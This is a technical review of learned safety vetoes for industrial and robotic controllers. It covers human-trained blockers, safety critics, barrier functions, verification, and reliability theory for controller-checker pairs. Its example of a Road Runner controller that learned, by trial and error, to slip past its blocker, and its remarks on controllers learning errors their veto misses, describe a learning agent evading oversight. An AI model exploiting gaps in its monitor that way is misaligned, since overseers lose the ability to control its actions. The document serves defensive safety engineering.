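The team chose the blocker's threshold to avoid missed hazards. They recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks far too many commands, and raising it until the controller has enough freedom to learn its task. In Pong, the system replaced every blocked command with "up". They also describe an alternative in which the controller keeps choosing until the blocker accepts a command. The blocker never rejects the command it scores as least dangerous, so at least one is always available.

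In Pong and Space Invaders, the system prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, it cut deaths per frame by a factor of 50, from 0.005 without oversight to 0.0001. Saunders and colleagues also trained controllers with penalties alone, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the controller periodically lost what it had learned about the penalty for entering the forbidden area and had to enter it again to relearn it. This is a good reason to keep a veto in place after training.

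An early version of the Road Runner blocker eventually failed. The controller could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the controller learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position unlike those in the blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to its level without oversight. The controller had no representation of the blocker and no aim of deceiving it. It found the gap by ordinary trial and error because dying was rewarded. An industrial controller that earns more reward close to a limit could find gaps in its veto model in the same way.

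The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels reduced the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 20, so a little careful checking may have helped more here than a large amount of extra data would have. The Pong blocker, by contrast, stopped even a controller that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden area, probably because the rule in Pong depends only on the paddle's height, whereas there are many ways to die in Road Runner.

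What the blocker learns also depends on which controller the person supervises. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) compares blockers trained on 500 to 2,000 steps of human oversight in a navigation task. Blockers trained while a person supervised a model-based controller, which learns to predict its surroundings, were on average 20% more accurate than those trained on a controller without such a model. The paper emphasises recall, the share of bad commands that the blocker catches, because a recall of 100% means no missed hazards.

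Training the blocker mainly takes human time for labelling. Saunders and colleagues calculate this time by multiplying the time per label, the average number of observations labelled to find one catastrophic example, and the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the controller had already been good at avoiding the forbidden area, with one catastrophic observation in 100,000, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

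The method also requires a process slow enough for someone to intervene. A person can intervene in a cooling plant whose settings change every few minutes, but not on an engine. Engineers could label a recording of the engine afterwards, but by then the engine would have carried out the unsafe commands.

### Predicting one step ahead

Dalal and colleagues train a model to predict a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, and compare the prediction with a limit. The model needs no safety labels, so every recorded step is a useful example, whether or not anything went wrong. The logged commands can come from any source, which is convenient because many plants have been run by a mixture of people and complicated software.

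Let *c*(*s*) be the quantity in the current state *s*, *C* its limit and *a* the proposed command. The model predicts the value in the next state, *s*′, as

*c*(*s*′) ≈ *c*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)<sup>T</sup>*a*

Here *g*(*s*) is a list of sensitivities, one for each part of the command. A sensitivity of 0.5 means each extra unit of that part adds 0.5 to the quantity. The superscript T means multiplying each sensitivity by the corresponding part of the command and adding the results. A small neural network calculates the sensitivities from the state. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values of *c*(*s*′).

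If the prediction is within the limit, the command passes unchanged. If not, the system sends the closest command that the model predicts to be safe, *a* − *λg*, where

*λ* = max(0, (*g*<sup>T</sup>*a* + *c* − *C*)/*g*<sup>T</sup>*g*)

Suppose the quantity is now 4, its limit is 5, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the proposed command is 3. The model predicts 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, which is 0.5 too high. This gives *λ* = 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the corrected command is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. The new prediction is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is at the limit. When a command has several parts, the formula changes each part in proportion to its sensitivity.

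The calculation takes only a few multiplications, so it suits a machine with a tight deadline. It is this simple because it assumes that a command's effect within one step is roughly proportional to the command's size, which is reasonable for a fan but doubtful for an engine close to misfire. It also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. If a fuel command is close to both the pressure limit and the misfire limit, correcting for one may violate the other. The formula doesn't include actuator limits either, so it may produce a negative valve opening.

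A larger weakness is that the model predicts only one step ahead. Kang illustrates this with a drone that flies straight towards a tree because there is no obstacle within the next step, and then can't turn in time. Dalal and colleagues allow for momentum by starting the correction before the machine reaches the real limit. In a simulated corridor with walls one unit apart, for example, correction begins 0.05 units from each wall. This works if the machine can always stop within that margin, so whoever sets the margin needs to know roughly what the stopping distance is.

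The network may return the wrong sensitivity for states missing from its records, and the formula cannot detect the error. If the true sensitivity in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the corrected command of 2 would raise the quantity to 6, well over the limit. If the network had the sign wrong, it would predict a fall in the quantity and let the original command through.

A model that predicts more accurately on average doesn't necessarily protect the machine better. Dalal and colleagues trained models on records in which each run kept a single random command throughout, instead of choosing a new one at every step. These models predicted the recorded values more accurately but protected the machine less well. A veto model has to predict what would happen if the command changed, and records with little variation contain less information about that.

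### The safety critic

A safety critic estimates the chance that a command will lead to failure at any later time, with less weight on more distant failures. Its inputs are the state and the command. Let *f* be 1 if the next state is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and let *γ* (gamma) be a discount factor a little below 1. The score *Q* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *f* + (1 − *f*)*γ*E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where *a*′ is the next command and E is the average over what might happen. If the next state is a failure, the score is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected score one step later, reduced by the discount.

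With *γ* = 0.9, a command that is certain to lead to failure scores 1 if the failure comes at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. attach *f* to the current state instead of the next one. This multiplies each score by another 0.9, so a threshold chosen for one version is wrong for the other.

The system rejects a command whose score is above the threshold, so the threshold also determines how far ahead the system can detect a failure. At 0.85, it blocks a command that makes failure certain at the second step but accepts one that makes it certain at the third. At 0.5, it can block a command that makes failure certain up to seven steps ahead, which is just over half a second on the Aachen engine. If *γ* is 0.99 instead, the same threshold extends this to 69 steps, or about five and a half seconds. The score combines probability with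 time, so 0.81 can mean certain failure at the third step or an 81% chance of failure at the first. An engineer might want to treat these cases differently.

Training passes the label backwards through the log. Suppose a log contains three consecutive commands and the third leads directly to a failure. At first, the critic scores all of them near zero. The formula sets a target of 1 for the third command, and training moves the critic's score towards it. The target for the second command then rises towards 0.9, and later the target for the first rises towards 0.81, so nobody has to choose how far before a failure to label commands as unsafe. If the log also contains many runs in which commands like the first were not followed by a failure, averaging over those runs can lower the score of a harmless command that happened to precede one.

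The score depends on what controls the machine after the command. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if some of the records come from a reckless early controller, a cautious command may get a high risk score because reckless commands followed it. They therefore train the critic on records in which it was already filtering the commands. For the same reason, a critic can become out of date when engineers retrain the primary controller or change the fallback, even if the machine hasn't changed.

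When a command gets a high score, Srinivasan and colleagues' design removes it and lets the primary controller choose among the others. Thananjeyan and colleagues' design instead hands control to a second learned controller, trained only to choose commands with low scores. This fallback controller learns from the critic, so it may choose a dangerous command that the critic wrongly scores as safe.

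Thananjeyan and colleagues update the primary controller using a record of the command it proposed rather than the one the machine carried out, so the controller can learn that its proposal led to the fallback's result. This is a different solution to the problem seen in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiments, where controllers trained only on replacement commands kept proposing unrecoverable ones.

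Castellano and colleagues object to the discount because it makes the critic inexact. Engineers then need a cautious threshold to compensate, and even with one, the machine may be unable to stay within the set of states classified as safe. The alternative Castellano and colleagues propose has no discount and outputs only 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. A command counts as unsafe if the current state is a failure, or if no later command can prevent one.

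Without a discount, the equation has more than one solution. A model that gives every command a score of 1 satisfies it, because each command is followed only by commands also scored as unsafe, but those scores can't separate safe commands from unsafe ones. A discount of 0.9, for example, rules this solution out, because each score would have to equal 0.9 times itself, which is true only of zero. Castellano and colleagues instead rule it out by including examples that they know in advance to be safe. Their method assumes a machine without randomness and a short list of possible commands, so it doesn't transfer directly to an engine with partly random combustion. It also assumes the best possible response after each command, so it would count a command as safe even if only a perfect controller could recover from it. That is too optimistic if the actual fallback is crude.

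Missing records can do more damage to a critic than to a classifier. If the critic wrongly gives an unfamiliar state a low score, the formula copies that error into the targets for the commands that lead there. Ju and colleagues reduce the risk by training several critics from different random starting points and averaging only the more pessimistic ones. Where records are sparse, the critics tend to disagree, and the pessimistic average falls. But the critics all learn from the same records, so they can all be wrong at once. The experimental results for safety critics come mainly from simulated robots.

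### Learned barrier functions

A barrier function is an attempt to prove that the machine is safe, rather than to estimate risk as a critic does. It assigns a number to each state. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) sets out the conditions it has to meet. The number must be zero or more in every state where the machine may start, and negative in every unsafe state. As the machine moves from state to state, the number may fall only at a limited rate, and the limit tightens as the number approaches zero. If these conditions hold, the machine can never get from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one.

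Suppose the rule is that the number *B* may lose at most 20% of its value in one step. From 10, it can fall to 8, then to 6.4, then to 5.12, getting closer to zero but never going below it. The controller therefore has much less freedom near the boundary than far from danger. The check predicts the next state, calculates *B* there and rejects the command if *B* has fallen too far. It looks only one step ahead, but *B* already accounts for danger further ahead. Kang's drone would turn early because *B* would already be low some distance from the tree.

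For simple machines, engineers can work out a barrier function by hand, which plays a similar role to the braking distance in the Neural Simplex example. For complicated machines, they can train a neural network to approximate one. Ju and colleagues do something close to this with their safety critic, which takes readings relevant to safety as input. One part of its training uses the window label as the target, so that states which stay safe for the whole window get a high value and the others a low one. A second part penalises the network if the value falls too quickly between two recorded safe states. Their filter then changes a command only as much as needed to keep the predicted value from falling too fast. One version needs a model of the machine's next step, while another takes the command as an extra input and learns its effect directly.

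Such training enforces the conditions only at the recorded states. The network's output may be positive in an unsafe state that nobody recorded, and the filter would then let the machine enter that state. A learned barrier function therefore does not prove that the machine will stay safe until someone has checked the conditions in every state the machine might reach.

### Checking a learned function before and during use

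Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, do that check before the machine runs. Their function works on the same principle but has the opposite sign, so zero or less means safe. If the machine starts anywhere in the certified region, the fallback controller must keep it there. During training, a search looks for states where the function breaks one of its conditions, and the network trains on these counterexamples. When the search stops finding any, an exact solver checks the whole range of states. It either proves that the conditions hold or returns another counterexample, in which case training resumes.

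Earlier searches found counterexamples one at a time by moving outwards from a starting guess, so they could miss a whole area of failures. Clement and colleagues use decision trees to map regions where the function is probably wrong, and draw counterexamples from those. On a simulated robot arm with six state variables, their certified region covered 70% of the states from which the fallback controller could stay safe, compared with 49% for the earlier method. On a pole balanced on a cart, it covered 45%, slightly less than the earlier method. Within the mathematical model, a certified function has no missed hazards, but the recoverable states outside its region are a source of false rejections.

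The filter applies the Simplex switching rule but uses the certified region instead of the recoverable one. In five simulated drives around randomly placed obstacles, a model racing car crashed every time under its ordinary controller, four times under the fallback controller alone and never with the filter. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average. The team also drove a physical model car around six obstacles on a track it had not used before. These results don't rest on the proof alone, because the car also braked whenever it was about to leave the certified region.

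The solver checks a neural network's approximation of how the machine behaves under the fallback controller, so the proof's guarantee holds only if that approximation is exact throughout the certified region. Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin for error, but someone would still have to establish how large the error can be. The networks are also small, with two layers of 32 units in the main experiments.

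Network size is a serious obstacle because verification time grows very quickly with it. In a satellite-docking example with six state variables, Henzinger and colleagues found that an existing tool verified a network with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds. A network with four such layers took about four minutes. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the tool hadn't finished after two hours.

A satellite on its way to a docking visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states, so checking the function in all of them is mostly unnecessary. A monitor can instead check it while the machine is running. At each step, the monitor calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the known limits on its thrust, and checks the conditions there. If the conditions don't hold, the monitor can trigger a fail-safe response. This doesn't require any knowledge of how the primary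 controller works.

Checking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite needed a new command only every 100 milliseconds. The same calculation could be too slow for the Aachen engine's 13-millisecond limit. For the network that the other tool couldn't verify in two hours, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the alarms may be unnecessary, because checking further ahead covers many states that the satellite will never reach. But checking only a few seconds ahead may leave too little time for the fail-safe response, especially if the satellite is already near the boundary.

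Both kinds of check require a trustworthy model of how the machine moves. Engineers know the equations for a satellite's motion well. For an HCCI engine, they would have to build such a model before they could formally prove anything, and they were learning from records to avoid building one.

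## What reliability theory says about a controller and its checker

Suppose the primary controller proposes an unsafe command one time in a thousand, and the veto model misses one unsafe command in a thousand. The chance that an unsafe command reaches the machine is the product of these rates, one in a million, only if the failures are independent, meaning that the veto model is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed than at any other time.

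Some situations, however, are hard for both models. The two might never fail in 99% of situations, but each fail independently one time in ten in the other 1%, such as cold starts. Each still fails only once in a thousand situations overall. But they fail together in one cold start in a hundred, and so in one situation in ten thousand overall, which is a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates suggests.

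### Shared difficulty

In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee turned this observation into a formula for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Littlewood and Miller later extended it to programs developed in different ways, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply their version to pairs of safety systems. For a controller and its veto model, let *θ*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the controller proposes an unsafe command in a given situation, and *θ*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the veto model would let it through. Their averages over all the situations the machine meets are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then

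P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

The last term, the covariance, is the average of (*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)(*θ*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>). It is positive if situations that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Here is an example in which 90% of situations are easy and 10% are hard:

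| | Easy situations | Hard situations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller proposes an unsafe command | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| Veto model would miss it | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.049 |
| Both fail | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.0059 × 0.049, or about 0.00029. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.0020, which is about seven times as high. The difference of 0.0017 is the covariance.

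The veto model's coverage, the share of would-be accidents it prevents, is only 66%, well below the 95% or so that one would calculate from its average miss rate of 4.9%. The gap arises because 85% of the controller's errors occur in hard situations, where the veto model is weak. Halving its miss rate in those situations would reduce joint failures by half, compared with only 0.2% for the same improvement in easy ones. Training it on more records of ordinary operation may therefore raise its test score without making the machine noticeably safer.

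A checker with a higher average miss rate can still be the better choice. Suppose another checker misses 10% of unsafe commands in easy situations but only 5% in hard ones. Its average miss rate is 9.5%, almost twice as high, but the joint failure rate falls to 0.00034, about a sixth of what it was. The covariance is now negative, so the controller and checker fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's original formula doesn't cover this case because it treats both programs as coming from the same development process and so having the same pattern of difficulty. The covariance is then a variance, which is never negative.

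### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The belief that redundancy multiplies reliability comes from hardware, where parts often wear out at different times. Eckhardt and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this belief does not automatically carry over to software, whose failures come from design faults.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.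 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

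Pairs of programs also differed widely in how often they failed together. One program failed 323 of the million tests. Another failed 936, including all 323 that the first failed, so it would have been useless as a backup to the first. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. Another program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine programs from Virginia.

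About half the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. The students had not copied from each other, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspect that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

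They caution that the result comes from one problem and short programs, and doesn't show that redundancy is useless. Supporters of redundant programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms were inaccurate. Littlewood and Rushby also mention, as evidence in favour of diversity, that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure. But such a record takes years to build up, and it doesn't show how much of the reliability comes from the diversity.

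The factor of ten between 126 and 1,255 does not apply to neural networks, which make different kinds of mistakes from students. But two networks can also be prone to errors on the same inputs, and they usually have more in common than the students did.

### What makes both models fail together

Sensors are the most obvious source of common-cause failures, since one drifting sensor can mislead both models. If a safe state and an unsafe one produce identical readings, training cannot teach the veto model to tell them apart. Even aircraft with diverse software can have this weakness. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. The algorithm had no diverse backup. A second sensor of the same type protects against a broken wire, but not against a condition that affects that type of sensor. Nuclear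 protection systems reduce this danger by measuring different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow.

Training the controller and its checker on the same records gives both models the same gaps. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list shared data and shared internal representations as causes of joint failure. They also note that the value of one model's evaluation of another depends on how independent that evaluation is. Training the veto model on test-bench failures and the controller on plant logs would help more than giving the two networks different architectures and training both on the same logs.

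Errors from a shared simulator are harder to notice. If the simulator makes fuel evaporate too quickly, both models learn the wrong behaviour for a cold engine. The two will still work well together when engineers test them in that simulator, because the test contains the same mistake. At least some of the tests therefore need the real machine or a simulator built by someone else.

Separate records and simulators still don't help with conditions that none of them contain, such as a new fuel or the plant's first severe heatwave, because both models then have to extrapolate. A checker that rejects unfamiliar states can reduce this risk, but it also makes more false rejections. A fixed limit based on the strength of the material can reduce the risk too, because the limit doesn't change in a heatwave.

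Computing hardware and the fallback also belong on the list. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, warns that one sensing, model or timing failure can defeat both the permission check and the fallback. For example, if the veto model and the fallback controller run on the same overloaded processor, the veto and the replacement command may both arrive late. The survey recommends testing safeguards separately and together.

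Two components can also share a mistaken requirement. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers and took its commands from whichever was rated healthier. The selected computer calculated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. A veto model that intervenes only when the primary controller reports a fault would have the same flaw.

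The covariance can also change after installation. A controller that keeps learning behind a veto model can learn to make errors that the veto model misses, as one of Saunders and colleagues' controllers did in the video game Road Runner. Simulation experiments have since measured how far coverage can fall after retraining.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance, but only for pairs in which one system might plausibly have no faults. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and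 so simple that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

Let *p* be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *q* the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. The argument goes as follows:

1. The pair can fail only if the complex system fails on this demand and the simple system is imperfect.
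2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple system, namely that it fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once *p* is known, this fact gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular demand.
4. The chance that the pair fails is therefore at most *p* × *q*.

The third step makes the multiplication valid. With two ordinary systems, if one fails, that suggests the demand is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Whether a system is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so the difficulty of the demand doesn't create this dependence.

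In practice, assessors have to estimate *p* and *q*, and one discovery may change both estimates. If the complex system fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the simple system may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate allowance *C* for causes common to both systems, which makes the bound approximately *C* + *p* × *q*. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p* and 1 in 100 for *q*, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Improving both *p* and *q* to 1 in 10,000 would cut their product by a factor of a thousand but the total by only about half, because *C* would not change. After that, work on the common causes would lower the total much more than further work on either system.

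The same reasoning applies to a controller and its checker, because an unsafe command gets through only if the controller proposes it and the checker fails to block it. This reasoning favours a small checker that engineers can verify completely. For example, a proof that a program calculates braking distance correctly covers every case, including the hard ones.

The argument does not help with a learned veto model that has a known error rate. If the model misses 1% of unsafe commands, it is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the bound becomes *C* + *p*, about the same as with no checker. The model may still prevent many accidents, as it does in the example with 66% coverage. To claim credit for preventing them, engineers have to measure how its errors coincide with the controller's.

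Even one dangerous failure in the final tests destroys a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole system must then be replaced, rather than just corrected for that one case. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" system, whose failure rate is so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection. A model that misses 1% of hazards falls far short of that standard too.

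A network that a solver has verified, such as the safety certificates of Clement and colleagues, might qualify as possibly perfect even though it is learned. *q* would then have to include the doubt about whether the proof's model of the machine is accurate. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) similarly learns a small monitor and then checks it for missed and false alarms against a probabilistic model of the system. But a monitor that matches its model perfectly can still make errors on the real machine. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) aims to learn monitors that overestimate the risk compared with an ideal monitor, but notes that even the ideal monitor can estimate the risk wrongly because its observations may not match the real state.

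### The case for a simple safety layer

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues for keeping learned models out of the safety function wherever conventional technology can do the job. If a simple, independent layer protects the machine, as a trip system protects a reactor, an unexpected command from the learned controller causes a shutdown instead of an accident. The shutdown is still expensive, but it's a reliability problem, which needs less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

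They also describe an intermediate layer that reduces the number of shutdowns. A monitor watches how the learned controller affects the machine and decides in each control cycle whether that controller or the plant's old control logic will run the next one. Engineers must still show that neither the monitor nor the learned controller can interfere with the safety layer. If they can, a mistake by the monitor mainly reduces production. A learned veto is probably easiest to justify here, because nobody has to claim that it is nearly perfect.

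A simple checker needs a simple description of the danger, and nobody has one for the Aachen engine. A program that provably enforces a fixed limit on each injector would still let harmful combinations through. Littlewood and Rushby define a perfect checker as one with no dangerous failures, so this program would be imperfect even if it met its written specification exactly. A much tighter limit could exclude the harmful combinations, but also much of the engine's useful range.

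Winther and Fredriksen accept that a monitor which judges commands limits how clever the controller can be, because it discards any command it doesn't recognise as acceptable, even a better one. They prefer to monitor the machine's state and intervene as late as possible. Intervening late suits a tank that fills over several minutes, but is too late for the Aachen engine.

### Relying on measured error rates

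Another answer to Littlewood and Rushby, given by Kaczmarek (2026), is that a machine's owner may need only a sufficiently low risk, not a perfect checker. According to Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured rates of missed failures and false alarms and a measured spread of delays, and uses these to derive a limit on the risk of failure over a given period.

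Suppose a veto model misses 1% of the controller's unsafe commands and vetoes another 0.2% too late to stop them. If the controller proposes 50 unsafe commands during a test campaign, the expected number that reach the machine is 50 × 0.012, or 0.6. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore at most 60%. Engineers can decide whether that is acceptable, given the damage one such command would do and the other protection on the machine.

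This calculation doesn't assume independence if the engineers measure the miss rate on the controller's own errors. In the example with easy and hard situations, that rate is 34%, and multiplying it by the controller's error rate of 0.0059 gives the correct result, 0.0020. Using the average miss rate of 4.9% would give a result that is too low.

To show with 95% confidence that a veto model misses fewer than 1% of unsafe commands, engineers need to test it on about 300 unrelated unsafe commands without a miss. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000. A good controller may take decades to produce that many in service, so most have to come from a test bench or simulator, which may not include hard situations in their real proportions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical testing cannot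 establish the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. They add that redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because testing at those rates cannot establish that redundant versions fail independently either.

Measured rates also become out of date. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this effect in its bound for a learned monitor:

P(missed failure) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1) + *TV*

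Here *δ* is the miss rate the designer aims for, and *n* is the number of examples used to set the alarm threshold. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the conditions during a fault differ from those in the examples, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With *δ* = 0.05, *n* = 99 and no change in conditions, the bound is 6%. If *TV* rises to 0.3, the bound becomes 36%. *TV* is hardest to estimate for conditions nobody has recorded.

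Al-Eryani objects that errors have no rate when an attacker chooses false measurements to mislead the monitor. Such errors are not random, so their past frequency doesn't limit their future frequency. A controller that keeps learning behind a fixed veto model creates a similar problem without an attacker. Measured rates are therefore most useful if the controller is frozen and operating conditions change slowly.

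### Rare hazards and frequent false rejections

The calculations so far cover missed hazards. A second checker can also intervene when it shouldn't, and Littlewood and Rushby point out that the rarity of real hazards does not reduce these errors.

Suppose a controller sends ten commands a second, or 864,000 a day, and one in a million is unsafe. The veto model detects 99% of the unsafe commands and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the safe ones. The controller then sends about 315 unsafe commands a year, and the veto model misses about three of them. But the veto model also rejects about 864 safe commands a day, or one every 100 seconds, and less than one unsafe command a day, so only about one rejection in a thousand is justified.

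The figure of three missed hazards a year holds only if the veto model catches 99% of this controller's own errors. If it caught 66%, as in the earlier example, it would miss about 107 a year.

The effect of 864 false rejections a day depends on the fallback. A large fan that keeps its previous speed for a tenth of a second will hardly be affected. Under the original one-way Simplex rule, the learned controller would run for less than two minutes on average before a false rejection handed control to the fallback. Reducing false rejections to one a day would require cutting the veto model's false rejection rate from one in a thousand to about one in 864,000. A threshold lenient enough for that would miss more hazards.

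Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that different machines need different compromises between missed hazards and false alarms. An aircraft's automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground must rarely intervene without cause, because an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission. Lift doors should almost never fail to detect a person, but they may occasionally reopen unnecessarily, because people can usually take the stairs. False alarms also erode confidence in the system, and operators who see a thousand rejections for every real hazard may well switch the veto model off.

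### Counting episodes instead of commands

Calculations like this one can mislead if engineers treat each command as a separate trial. A tenth of a second after one command, the machine's state and sensor readings are almost the same, and the controller probably proposes almost the same command. If the veto model missed the first unsafe command, it will probably miss the next. Littlewood and Rushby calculate failure rates over time by assuming that whether a protection system needs to act in one cycle is independent of every other cycle. That is a reasonable approximation when cycles are very short and demands very rare, but it doesn't fit a run of thirty unsafe commands during one bad start.

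Suppose the 315 unsafe commands a year come in ten episodes of about three seconds each, and the veto model misses 1% of them. If misses were independent, the three missed commands would probably fall in different episodes, and the veto model would block the roughly thirty other unsafe commands in each. A slow machine might not be harmed at all. If the veto model instead caught or missed each episode as a whole, the same 1% miss rate would mean that it would miss one episode about every ten years, but all thirty or so commands in that episode would reach the machine.

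False rejections can also cluster. The 864 a day could be spread evenly through the day, or they could all fall in one 86-second block every morning and prevent the controller from starting the plant.

It is therefore better to count episodes. An episode might begin when the controller first proposes an unsafe command and end once its proposals have been safe for a minute. The veto model catches the episode only if it intervenes before the damage is done. It may have to veto the first unsafe command on an engine, while the tenth may be early enough on a cooling plant. Engineers can measure false rejections by counting the safe runs in which the veto model intervenes at least once. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) aims for this kind of guarantee, limiting the chance of a false alarm across all the times the monitor samples the system, rather than at each one separately.

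Counting this way makes test results look much less impressive. A year of operation at ten commands a second contains 315 million commands, but if the controller got into a dangerous situation only ten times, the year tested the veto model's ability to prevent accidents only ten times. Even if the veto model caught all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as one in four.

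## What simulation experiments have found

Simulators can supply the dangerous episodes that are rare in real operation, but researchers have tested learned vetoes mainly on simulated robots, vehicles and textbook control problems, rather than on simulated engines or plants. Error rates measured on a walking robot don't transfer to a compressor. The experiments are still useful for studying how a controller and its checker affect each other, which is hard to observe on a real machine.

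### Failures with and without a safety critic

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested their safety critic on three simulated tasks. In the first, a small agent has to reach a goal while random noise disturbs its steps. The short route is a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and the long route goes around them. In the second, a four-legged robot has to walk at 0.4 metres per second without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand has to turn a cube without dropping it.

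Each controller first practised an easier version of its task, such as walking at 0.3 metres per second, and the critic learned from its failures. The critic then filtered the controller's commands while the controller learned the full task. For comparison, other controllers had the same practice but no critic.

With the critic, the agent fell into the lava about 1% of the time while learning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with the critic and roughly three times as often without it. It also learned faster and more steadily with the critic, because fewer of its runs ended early in a fall. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but the critic was too cautious on this task, and the controller without one became better at turning the cube.

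These failure rates exclude failures during the practice phase, which took 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for the hand. The team also used that phase to tune the critic's threshold and discount, because testing different values on the full task would have been unsafe. On an industrial machine, both the practice failures and the tuning would have to happen on a test bench or in a simulator.

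The agent took the long way round the lava when the critic rejected every command that scored above 0.05, but crossed the bridge when the threshold was 0.2. With the team's default settings, a threshold of 0.1 and a discount of 0.7, the critic can reject a command that makes failure certain only if the failure comes within six steps.

If the critic rejects every command the controller tries, the system sends the one with the lowest score. In these experiments, such commands typically steadied the robot but kept it from achieving much for the rest of the run. Doing little is acceptable for a robot that can stand still, but an engine driving a generator has to keep delivering power. Recovery RL, a design by Thananjeyan and colleagues, at least trains a second controller to take over in this situation.

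### Predicting violations from the controller's own estimates

A veto works only if the warning comes early enough. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) measured how early a learned monitor could predict that a controller's run would end in a safety violation. The monitor reads the controller's Q-values, not the machine's state. Q-values are the controller's estimates of how much reward will follow each possible command.

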